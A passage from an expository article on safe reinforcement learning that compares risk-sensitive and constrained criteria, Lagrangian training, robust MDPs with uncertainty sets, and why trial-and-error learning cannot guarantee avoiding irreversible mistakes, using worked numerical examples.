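B has a variance of 19, so A scores higher for any positive κ. But the same formula can rank a better policy below a worse one, because it penalises unexpectedly low costs as much as unexpectedly high ones. A policy that costs 1 in half of all episodes and nothing in the other half is never worse than A and often better. Its variance is 0.25, so with κ = 3 it scores −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25, below A's score of −1. This cannot happen with exponential utility, because lowering the cost of any episode always improves its value. García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare, severe losses, and that optimising the mean minus the variance is NP-hard in general.

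### Criteria that set a limit

All of these objectives mix harm with reward. A constrained MDP keeps them apart: the agent maximises return while a separate cost stays within a limit d. Its standard form, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, limits the expected cost:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Researchers usually discount the costs, as they do the rewards. They can also add more limits of the same kind. García and Fernández mention an early use outside the laboratory, a tax collection system for New York State whose constraints represented legal rules, business requirements and limited resources.

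The best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random. If a short route has a cost of 2 and a long one has a cost of 0, a limit of 1 on the average cost allows the robot to take the short route half the time. An owner may find it odd that the robot may take the short route at random but not every time.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint, including limits on the expected total cost, limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, and several stricter constraints.

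A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode:

P(C > c) ≤ δ

With c = 5 and δ = 1%, A passes and B fails, since B exceeds 5 in 5% of episodes. The constraint does not depend on how far an episode exceeds c, so replacing the lamp with a priceless vase would not change the result. A common variant, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during the episode.

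Conditional value at risk does count the size of the loss. For costs, CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. Over the worst 5% of episodes, CVaR is 20 for B and 1 for A. Over the worst 10%, B's CVaR is 10, because half of those episodes cost 20 and the other half cost nothing.

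Some papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all costs at or above the cut-off F⁻¹(1 − α). This definition fails when many episodes have exactly the same cost. For B at 5%, the cut-off is 0 because 95% of episodes have zero cost. All episodes have a cost of 0 or more, so the simpler formula averages all of them and gives 1, which would make B look as safe as A. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the integral, which handles such ties correctly.

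Designers must also decide whether the fraction applies to whole episodes or to each step. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* studies iterated CVaR, which applies it at every step. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a cost of 20. The average total cost over the worst 5% of episodes is 21. Iterated CVaR takes the worst 5% of outcomes at each step, which gives 20 + 20 = 40. As the fraction shrinks to zero, iterated CVaR approaches Heger's worst-case criterion.

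An almost-sure limit leaves no room for bad luck at all:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

With d = 5, A passes and B fails. Stricter still can be a limit on every single step, which then holds in every state the agent can reach:

P(c(s, a) ≤ ξ) = 1 at each step

This criterion suits harms that do not accumulate. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware. With ξ = 0, which allows no cost at any step, both A and B fail.

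| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 20 |
| Exponential utility with β = 0.1, as an equivalent certain cost | 1 | 2.77 |
| Expected cost plus 0.1 × variance | 1 | 2.9 |
| Expected cost at most 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Chance of a cost above 5 at most 1% | Passes | Fails |
| CVaR over the worst 5% at most 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Cost never above 5 | Passes | Fails |
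| No cost at any step | Fails | Fails |

### Which limits imply which

If a policy's cost never exceeds a limit d, its CVaR is also at most d. A CVaR of at most d guarantees two weaker properties. The expected cost is at most d, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. The chance of exceeding d is at most α, because otherwise every episode in the worst fraction α would cost more than d, and the CVaR, which is their average cost, would too.

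A chance constraint does not limit the average. A policy that costs 1,000 in 0.5% of episodes passes the 1% test on costs above 5, and its average cost is 5. An expected-cost limit does restrict bad episodes, but only loosely. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality applies:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ E[C] ÷ t

With an average cost of 1, the chance of a cost of 20 or more is at most 5%, and B reaches this bound. By similar reasoning, CVaR is at most E[C] ÷ α, and B reaches that bound too, at 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. To use Markov's inequality to guarantee at most a 1% chance of a cost above 5, a designer would have to lower the expected-cost limit to 0.05. That would exclude A, even though A never costs more than 1.

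Another inequality connects the chance of any violation with the expected number of violations:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations]

The chance of at least one violation in an episode is no greater than the expected number of violations, because every episode with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. Wachi and colleagues use this bound to show that a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a cautious substitute for a joint chance constraint, which is hard to optimise directly. The substitute can be far too cautious. Suppose policy A takes one unsafe step in every episode, while policy B takes 20 in a row in 5% of episodes. Both have one expected violation per episode, but the chance of at least one is 100% for A and only 5% for B. If a single unsafe step is already a disaster, B is much the better policy. Which policy is more dangerous therefore depends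 on the kind of harm the robot can cause, which the average does not show.

The inequality also fails if the count is discounted. With γ = 0.9, a certain fall after 20 steps contributes 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a limit of 0.15 on the discounted count would allow a policy under which the robot always falls.

Wachi and colleagues also convert limits on a total into limits on single steps, by keeping track of the remaining budget. If the limit for an episode is 5 and the robot has already incurred costs of 2 and 1, the next step may cost at most 2. With discounting, the budget η starts at d and follows

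new η = (old η − cost of the step) ÷ γ

This works well for an almost-sure limit. The agent can observe how much of its budget it has used, so it knows what remains at every step, and staying within the remaining budget at every step is equivalent to staying within the total.

They claim a similar conversion of the expected-cost limit into a limit on the expected cost of each step, but here the thresholds depend on the policy. Suppose there are two steps, no discounting and a limit of 1. A policy with a cost of 1 on only the first step is acceptable, and so is one with a cost of 1 on only the second. Fixed thresholds that allow both policies must be at least 1 for each step, so they also allow a policy with a cost of 1 on both steps, which exceeds the limit. Nobody can therefore set equivalent step limits in advance, and an algorithm designed for fixed thresholds does not necessarily solve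 the original problem.

The surveys disagree about whether limits on single steps are easier to work with than limits on totals. Wachi and colleagues think they are, in theory and in practice. Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder, because the policy must respect them whatever the random outcome. The two views concern different tasks. Checking one proposed action against a known limit is easier than predicting the total cost of a whole episode, but guaranteeing that an acceptable action will always be available can be much harder. For example, the turbine at high fuel ran out of acceptable actions several steps before anything went wrong.

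### Finding a policy with a Lagrange multiplier

If the agent knew the MDP, it could solve the expected-cost problem exactly by linear programming. The unknowns x(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) × c(s, a). Both are linear in x, as is the condition that the agent can only leave states it has entered. A standard solver finds the best values of x, and in each state s the policy chooses action a with probability proportional to x(s, a).

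A learning agent has no transition probabilities to put into the program. The usual method instead folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price per unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the ordinary return with r − λc as the reward. Any standard algorithm can look for it. The method then searches for the right price:

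1. Choose a starting value for λ, often zero or close to it.
2. Run some episodes and estimate the average cost.
3. Improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward.
4. Change λ to max[0, λ + η(average cost − d)], where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a robot has a near route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, and a far route with a reward of 6 and no cost. The limit is 1. The near route is better as long as 10 − 3λ is greater than 6, so the robot should switch at λ = 4/3. With η = 0.25, and assuming that the robot finds the best route for the current price immediately, learning goes like this:

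| Round | λ | Route | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Near | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Near | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | Near | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.50 | Far | 0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | Near | 3 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 1.75 | Far | 0 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 1.50 | Far | 0 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | Near | 3 | 1.75 |

From round 5 on, the robot takes the near route once in every three rounds. Its average cost over the cycle is 1, but in a third of the rounds the cost is three times the limit. The correct solution is a single policy that picks the near route at random with probability 1/3, which gives a return of 7.33. The two routes are equally good at λ = 4/3, so λ alone does not determine how often the robot should use each.

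Altman's theory guarantees that this Lagrange multiplier exists. Under mild conditions the problem has strong duality, meaning that if the agent always responds to the multiplier with its best policy, the lowest value of L over all multipliers equals the best return within the limit. A final multiplier of zero means the limit does not reduce the agent's best return, while a high one means that a slightly looser limit would bring much more reward.

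### Why the policy breaks the limit while it learns

In the example, the robot exceeds the limit in each of the first three rounds, and at this step size it has no other way to find the right multiplier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the multiplier as its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations. With η = 0.25, the multiplier rises from 0 to 4/3 only after violations add up to at least 5.3. A larger η would require a smaller total, but the multiplier would then overshoot by more. Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early violations, but the agent may then be too cautious to learn its task, and few designers know in advance what value counts as high for a new problem.

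Real agents add further delays. Their policies improve gradually, so the cost keeps rising or falling for some time after the penalty weight has changed, and they estimate the average cost from a limited number of noisy episodes. Controllers that react only to accumulated error similarly respond late, overshoot and swing back.

A remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 adds two terms to the penalty, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. This is PID control, which many industrial machines use. Zhang and colleagues object that it needs careful tuning for each task. Their method continually estimates the disturbances that push the cost up or down and corrects for them. In their tests, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. Part of the method is to relax the limit at first. If an untrained agent has a cost of 75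 and the limit is 25, the method starts with a target of 75 and lowers it smoothly. This avoids violent swings but deliberately allows violations early in training.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update instead. The agent may change its policy only a little at a time, and only in ways that it predicts will respect the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as keeping training safe, and give the bound behind the claim. After an update, the expected cost is at most

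d + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any one state. With common settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and an ε of only 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so with these settings the bound guarantees nothing. CPO may still do well in practice, but experiments have to show that.

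Setting a limit in every state makes the multiplier that weights safety violations harder to learn, because a value suitable beside a staircase would be far too high in the middle of the kitchen. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. According to the paper, such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier and can spread a high value from a hazard to the safe area around it. To counter this, the method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

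Few methods that limit expected cost guarantee safety during training. In Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms, 17 papers present methods that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, and only one of these methods guarantees safety during training. Nine of the ten papers with an almost-sure limit on every step provide this guarantee, but they rely on additional assumptions, such as a known set of safe states or a model of how the system moves.

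### What the average conceals

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that expected cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They illustrate this with two paths around a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. One path stays inside the zone for up to 8 steps in a row, and the other for at most 3. They consider the longer stay more dangerous and less instructive, since an agent learns more about the edge of a zone by touching it briefly.

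One proposed measure is expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Each episode's score is its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps divided by the episode's length. EMCC takes the highest score in each batch of episodes and averages the worst tenth of these batch scores, separately for each third of training.

In their hardest test of this kind, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost per step over all of training, 0.11, but in the last third EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. An average over training would not have shown this difference. WCSAC had the higher EMCC even though it, unlike CPO, limits CVaR, which shows that controlling the total cost of bad episodes does not control how the cost arises within them.

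Other comparisons in the study are less reliable because some algorithms collect 10 or 20 episodes per batch and others only one. The highest value among 20 episodes will usually exceed the value of a single episode, even if both agents behave identically. On one task, TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses large batches, scored 0.58 late in training, while SAC-Lagrangian, which uses single episodes, scored 0.21 despite having twice the cost per step. The difference in batch size could explain part of this gap. It cannot explain the result for CPO, which had the larger batches and still scored lower.

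A low EMCC also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. On three of the tests, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values late in training because it had settled on driving straight through the forbidden zone by the shortest path. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. EMCC also measures how long a violation lasts, which doesn't always reflect how severe it is, so a one-step crash counts for less than three steps of harmless trespassing.

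Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the expected cost. They then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst episodes. This average ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

A Lagrangian agent treats policies A and B as interchangeable because it updates the Lagrange multiplier using only the difference between the average cost and the limit. Two policies with the same average cost therefore produce the same update, however bad their worst episodes are.

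Most of these policies were not safe on average either, as only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task met the expected-cost limit. This was CPO on the simplest task, with an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. It barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms. The clearest case of the pattern in the paper's title is therefore a policy that achieves very little.

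Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. These included a remaining budget that the agent could observe, penalties driven by CVaR, and networks that predict the tail for each action. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. A limit on CVaR describes the problem better than a limit on the average, but these runs did not produce a policy that met the CVaR limit.

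On walking and running tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, a method that penalises CVaR met the tail limit in every training run on three of four tasks. Variants of it did the same on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them, including one that penalised only the average cost. They suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can often complete an episode that is both safe and rewarding. On one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were both. This remains a hypothesis, because at least one method succeeded on every walking or running task and none did on any navigation task, so the type of task could also explain the difference. Each tail estimate also rests on ten episodes, and most results rest on three training runs.

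### The case for expected cost

Expected cost became the standard because the expected total is the sum of the expected costs of the steps, so the agent can learn it with the same methods as the return. That property also makes the linear program and the price method possible, and it means that the best policy needs no memory of earlier steps. CVaR and chance constraints on an episode's total don't have this property. Whether the next scrape pushes the total over 5 depends on the cost so far, so the agent has to keep a running total.

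For many kinds of harm, the average is also the right quantity to use. Kushwaha and colleagues mention average violation rates and total resource use. Suppose a company runs 1,000 episodes and the costs are repair bills. If policy A costs 1,000 in total and policy B costs about 1,000, give or take about 140, the company has little reason to prefer either.

Defenders can also reply that the fault often lies in how costs are assigned, not in averaging them. If one broken lamp is worse than 20 scrapes, it should cost more than 20 scrapes. If what matters is whether a disaster happens at all, the designer can use Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted signal for error states as the cost, so that limiting the expected cost limits the probability of disaster. *SteinGate* (2026) generalises this idea by limiting the expected value of a chosen function of the total cost. A steep function gives high-cost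 episodes more weight.

Tetteh and Fleming's own results give some support to expected cost as a criterion. On the walking and running tasks, whenever an algorithm's average cost was within the limit, so was its tail cost averaged over the training runs. In single training runs, Lagrangian agents with a stricter limit on the average also produced policies with safe tails and good returns. *BCPPO* (2026) acknowledges that an average does not control the tail, but keeps the expected-cost limit and adds a penalty for actions on which an ensemble of cost estimates disagrees.

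Limiting the average harm per episode does not help when later good episodes cannot offset a bad one. A company can average repair bills over 1,000 episodes, but if one episode in 20 injures a child, the 19 harmless episodes do not reduce that harm. In such cases, the designer should limit the probability of injury.

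## Safety criteria for an environment whose model is uncertain

A limit on expected cost or on the chance of a fall is only as good as the probabilities the agent puts into it. Suppose a robot can attempt a task that pays 10 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails, or do nothing, which pays 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its average value is

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

so the robot should attempt the task if p is above 5/6. It has tried ten times and succeeded nine times. Whether it should try again depends on how it treats its ignorance of p.

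### Four values for one action

The simplest method treats the observed success rate as the true one. With p = 0.9, the attempt is worth +4. This point estimate would be the same after nine million successes in ten million trials, so it does not reflect how little the robot knows.

A Bayesian agent averages over its beliefs about the environment:

maximise over π: E[R(π, P)], averaged over the possible environments P

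Here R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in environment P. If the robot initially considers every value of p equally likely, then after nine successes in ten attempts its average p is 5/6. Another attempt is worth 0, so the robot is indifferent. The result depends on the initial beliefs. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative to the uniform one, gives an average p of 0.864 and a value of +1.8, so the robot would try again.

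The robust criterion ignores the average and judges each policy by the worst environment in an uncertainty set 𝒫:

maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, suggests building the uncertainty set from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. For nine successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval is about 0.555 to 0.997. At the lower end, the attempt is worth about −17, so the robot does nothing.

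Delage and Mannor studied a percentile criterion in 2010. It looks for the policy with the highest value y that the agent can promise with a chosen confidence:

maximise over π and y: y, subject to P(R(π, P) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability here is taken over possible environments. With a uniform prior and ε at 5%, there is a 95% probability that p is above 0.636, which makes the attempt worth about −12. With ε at 50%, the value is +1.1, so the robot tries again.

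| Criterion | 9 successes in 10 | 900 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | +4 | +4 |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | 0 | +3.95 |
| Percentile, ε = 5% | −12 | +3.0 |
| Robust, 95% interval | −17 | +2.8 |

After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the attempt is the better choice under all four criteria. The robust choice has changed only because there is more data, as the payoffs and the observed success rate are the same as before. Ninety successes in 100 trials are not enough, because the robust value is then still about −0.6. By contrast, Heger's worst-case criterion gives −50 however many trials the robot has seen.

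But a robust robot won't collect those trials itself, because after ten attempts it chooses to do nothing, which never narrows the interval. Someone has to supply the data from elsewhere or give the robot a separate reason to explore.

If the uncertainty set has a 95% chance of containing the true environment, the robust policy's expected return has at least a 95% chance of matching or exceeding its calculated worst case, as Grand-Clément notes. The robust criterion therefore gives a cautious answer to the percentile problem. In this example, it is more cautious than necessary because only a low p can hurt the robot, yet a two-sided interval reserves half of its 5% error allowance for values of p above the interval. A one-sided bound starts at 0.606 and gives a worst case of about −14.

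The alternatives are hard to compute for tasks with many steps, which makes the gap less important. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, cites Delage and Mannor's work among the evidence that planning becomes intractable when transition probabilities are uncertain. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the Bayesian average is also intractable in general, even if the agent considers only two environments possible.

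### The robust Bellman equation

Two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to plan against the worst model over many steps. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits both with extending MDPs to sets of transition probabilities. Their central equation is

v(s) = max over a: min over P(s, a) in 𝒫(s, a): Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

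where the sum runs over the next states s′ and v(s) is the best return the agent can guarantee from state s. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a known MDP. An agent can solve it by repetition:

1. Guess a value for every state, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, find the allowed probabilities that give the lowest result. If the set consists of intervals, this means shifting as much probability as they allow towards the next states with the worst outcomes.
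3. Give each state the value of its best action under those probabilities.
4. Return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds make it a hundred times smaller.

Step 2 looks at one state and one action at a time. This is valid only if the probabilities allowed for one state and action do not depend on those for any other, so that the set contains every combination. Researchers call this property rectangularity, because a rectangle contains every combination of the horizontal and vertical coordinates it spans. They often describe the minimum as the move of an opponent, "nature", who picks the model. In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses separately in each state. In an sa-rectangular set, which the equation above assumes, it also chooses separately for each action. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity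 of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) explains that in the sa-rectangular case, nature can observe the agent's action before choosing the probabilities.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because finding the worst model for a fixed policy becomes an MDP, which standard methods can solve. In this MDP, nature's actions in each state are the allowed probabilities, and its reward is the agent's loss.

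Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a town map. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at home, and nature chooses where the streets take it so as to minimise its return. The probabilities of moving into each place must add up to one, a condition that links all the places. The lowest possible return would come from a tour that visits every other place once before returning home. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient general method. An algorithm that could calculate the agent's worst-case return would also solve this problem.

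Grand-Clément also proves the converse, that a closed, convex set must be s-rectangular if it gives the right answer through a Bellman equation for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting state. Some rectangular sets are computationally harder than others. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives efficient bounds for sets that limit either the largest change in the probabilities or the sum of the changes, and hardness results for some other measures of distance.

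### Why rectangular sets can be too pessimistic

A drone has to deliver a parcel and fly back. The wind blows from the east or the west all day, but the drone does not know which. It has a 10% chance of running out of power on a flight into the wind, and no chance on a flight with the wind behind it. Whichever way the wind blows, one of the two flights is against it, so the risk is 10%. A rectangular set also allows the wind to reverse at the halfway point. In the worst case, both flights are then against the wind, and the risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

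The room with two unmarked exits, one leading home and the other over the stairs, shows how sa-rectangularity differs from s-rectangularity. A robot that picks an exit by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of getting home, whichever exit is the right one. An s-rectangular set can preserve this guarantee by including only models in which one exit is safe. An sa-rectangular set allows the result of each exit to vary separately, so it also includes a model in which both lead over the stairs. The guaranteed chance of getting home is then zero, even though the robot knows that one exit is safe.

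Rectangular sets overstate risk even when the unknowns are unrelated. Suppose a robot passes 20 squares beside a drop, and has separately estimated that the skid rate on each is about 1% and at most 5%. If every skid there ends in a fall, the estimates of 1% imply an 18% risk of falling. The robust calculation assumes 5% on every square, which gives 64%, even though it is very unlikely that all 20 estimates are that far too low.

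Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a less pessimistic model in 2012 called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the true probabilities can depart from the estimates only a limited number of times per episode. If three departures are allowed, the calculated risk beside the drop is 28%. The model's weakness, as Grand-Clément points out, is that the agent has to know how many departures have already occurred. A robot that only sees whether it skidded can't count them, because it can't tell a square with a 5% chance of skidding from one with a 1% chance.

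Another approach, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared unknown factors. The problem is solvable if rewards depend only on the current state and action. But Grand-Clément proves that in this case each memoryless policy has the same worst-case return as in the corresponding sa-rectangular set, so sharing the factors doesn't reduce the pessimism.

Robust planning can also remove the agent's reason to learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent reaches a fork every second step. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent does not know which. With γ = 0.9, an agent without memory can guarantee a return of at most 2.37, by tossing a coin every time. An agent that remembers the result of its first try can pick the right action from then on, which guarantees 4.29. But if the uncertainty set also contains every mixture of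 the two environments, as a set of intervals would, the worst case is the mixture where both actions lead to the reward half the time. The agent has nothing to learn there, so the guarantee falls back to 2.37. For any closed, convex, s-rectangular set, some memoryless policy is optimal. This makes planning much simpler, but an agent that follows such a policy does not use what it finds out until somebody recalculates the set.

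### When caution about chance equals caution about the model

Exponential utility, one of the criteria for a random but known environment, turns out to be a robust criterion in disguise. Osogami proved the equivalence for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Written for returns, the underlying identity is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)] = min over P′: E′[R] + (1/β) KL(P′, P)

The left side describes an agent that knows the environment P and is averse to the risk of low returns by chance. The right side describes an agent that cares only about the average return, E′[R], but whose environment may follow another model P′ instead of P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P′, P), is the sum of P′ log(P′/P) over the outcomes. It is zero if the models agree and grows as they differ, so the right side adds a larger term to the average return when P′ is further from P. A higher β makes this added term smaller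 for the same divergence.

Suppose the robot knows that its task succeeds exactly 90% of the time, and β is 0.02. The left side gives −0.4, so the robot refuses the attempt although its average value is +4. The right side reaches its minimum when the failure rate is raised from 10% to about 27%. The average value then falls to −6.2, and the divergence is 0.115, which gives a penalty of 5.7 when divided by β. Adding the unrounded average and penalty again gives about −0.4.

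Osogami's paper sets the penalty's weight equal to the risk parameter, but the weight should be the parameter's reciprocal, as in Grand-Clément's version. With a weight of 0.02 instead of 50, nature could make failure certain while incurring almost no penalty, and the two sides would not match.

In an MDP, the same trade-off applies at every step, where nature can distort the transition but incurs a penalty for doing so. An agent can solve this robust problem with the methods for exponential utility. Osogami proves a similar result for iterated CVaR, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that the CVaR of a total cost equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a budget. For iterated CVaR, nature gets a new budget at every step, which is why iterated CVaR was 40 in the earlier two-step example and ordinary CVaR was 21.

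García and Fernández distinguish the worst case due to randomness from the worst case due to ignorance. Because of the equivalence, a single formula can express caution about either, but an agent may need different settings for each.

One reason is that the set of distortions behind exponential utility does not shrink as data accumulate. With an estimated success rate of 0.9 and β = 0.02, the exponential-utility value is −0.4 after ten trials and after a million. This is correct if a loss of 50 is that serious, because no amount of data removes a 10% chance of failure. But it makes no sense as a response to ignorance, which more data would reduce. The robust value with confidence intervals rises from −17 to +2.8 as data accumulate, and eventually approaches +4.

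Exponential utility also ignores dangers that the estimated model rules out. The divergence is infinite if P′ allows an outcome that has zero probability under P, so the worst-case model never includes such an outcome. Suppose the robot has succeeded in all ten of its trials and estimates its failure rate as zero. Exponential utility then values the attempt at +10 for every β, however cautious. The 95% interval for the success rate has a lower bound of 0.69, which gives a robust value of −8.5. For an agent that has not yet had an accident, the choice between these two criteria matters more than the choice of β.

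A designer who wants both kinds of caution can apply a risk-sensitive criterion within each model and then take the worst result over the set. With β = 0.01 and a known success rate of 0.9, the attempt is worth +2.1. If the rate is instead estimated from 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the value under the worst model is +0.6, and if it is estimated from nine successes in ten trials, that value falls to −21.

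### Cost limits that hold in every possible model

Keeping harm separate from reward is as useful under ignorance as it is under chance. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the robust constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its worst-case return while every constraint holds under the worst model for that constraint. For a single cost limit d, this is

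maximise over π: min over P of E[R], subject to max over P of E[C] ≤ d

Bridge B passed the earlier limit of 15% per crossing because its average risk was 10%. It fails the robust limit until an inspection removes "rotten" from the set of possibilities.

The limit can also restrict how often the agent takes a risk. Suppose a shortcut always saves ten minutes but sometimes ends in a collision, and the limit is an average of 0.15 collisions per trip. After one collision in ten trips, the estimated rate is 0.1, so an ordinary constrained agent takes the shortcut every time. The robust agent uses the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate, 0.445, so it takes the shortcut on only 34% of trips (0.15 ÷ 0.445). After 100 collisions in 1,000 trips, the upper end is 0.12, and the robust agent also takes the shortcut every time.

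The definition takes the worst case for the return and the worst case for the cost separately, so the two can come from different models. Suppose an untested floor is either slippery, which makes the robot fast but prone to falling, or rough, which makes it slow but steady. The agent will judge its speed as if the floor were rough and its risk of falling as if it were slippery. The cost limit still holds on both floors, but the agent may reject a policy that would have done well on either. If the set of models is wide, there may be no policy that meets the limit in every model, and the designer then has to collect data, relax the limit or provide an action that is known to be safe.

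Finding a good policy is also harder than in an ordinary constrained MDP. The Lagrange multiplier method relies on strong duality, which holds partly because a single memoryless policy can reproduce the average return and cost of any mixture of two policies. The right memoryless policy depends on the transition probabilities, so when these are uncertain, a policy that matches the mixture in one model may not match it in another. The usual argument for strong duality then no longer works. The 2025 paper's method does not rely on strong duality, as its title indicates.

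### Where the set comes from, and what lies outside it

The designer's choice of uncertainty set matters more than any of the formulas. If the set contains only the point estimate, the robust value of the robot's attempt is +4. If it contains every success rate from 0 to 1, the value is −50, the same as under Heger's criterion.

Confidence intervals still leave the designer to choose between these extremes, because a large task needs many intervals. If a robot has 100 uncertain combinations of state and action, each with its own 95% interval, about five of the intervals will miss the true value. A simple way to be 95% sure that all 100 are right is to raise the confidence of each to 99.95%. For an action that succeeded in nine of ten trials, this lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.555 to about 0.32, and the robust value from −17 to −31. A robot that plans with these wider intervals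 will attempt very little, but with the 95% intervals the guarantee will probably fail for at least one combination.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that the uncertainty set could contain any parameter of the environment, not just its transitions. Unknown rewards alone are easier to handle than unknown transitions. Grand-Clément shows that an agent that knows the transitions can plan for the worst rewards even if the set is not rectangular.

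If the true environment lies outside the set, the robust value guarantees nothing. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error under the conditions in which the data were collected, but not for a change in those conditions. Suppose the robot recorded its 900 successes in 1,000 attempts on dry days, and its success rate on wet days is 0.6. The interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92, which gives a robust value of +2.8 per attempt, but the real value on wet days is −14.

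The robot could watch for results that are very unlikely under every model in its set. About eight of 20 wet-day attempts should fail. Even at the lowest success rate in the set, the chance of eight or more failures is about 1 in 700, so that would be strong evidence that the set is wrong. By then, the robot would have earned 120 from its successes and lost 400 on its failures.

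## Why trial and error alone cannot be safe, and what asking for help adds

A robot that loses 50 points on each failed attempt can learn from its failures that its uncertainty set was wrong, and change its plan. If the first failure destroys the robot, it learns the same thing too late to use it. The argument that trial and error alone cannot be safe generalises this case. It has three premises:

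- Some mistakes are irreversible.
- The agent cannot rule out that an action it has never tried is one of them.
- To be sure of learning the best behaviour, the agent has to try every action that might belong to it.

If all three are true, an agent cannot be guaranteed to learn the best behaviour unless it eventually risks a fatal action.

### Two environments with opposite traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example with two possible environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and can't find out from anything it observes before its first action.

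Suppose the agent will act for 10,000 steps and takes action a first with probability p. Its expected loss is about 10,000 × (1 − p) in the first environment and 10,000 × p in the second. These add up to 10,000, so whatever p is, the agent expects to lose at least 5,000 in one of the two environments. The agent learns which environment it is in after a single action, faster than in most learning problems, but if that action was wrong, it can no longer use the knowledge to reduce its loss.

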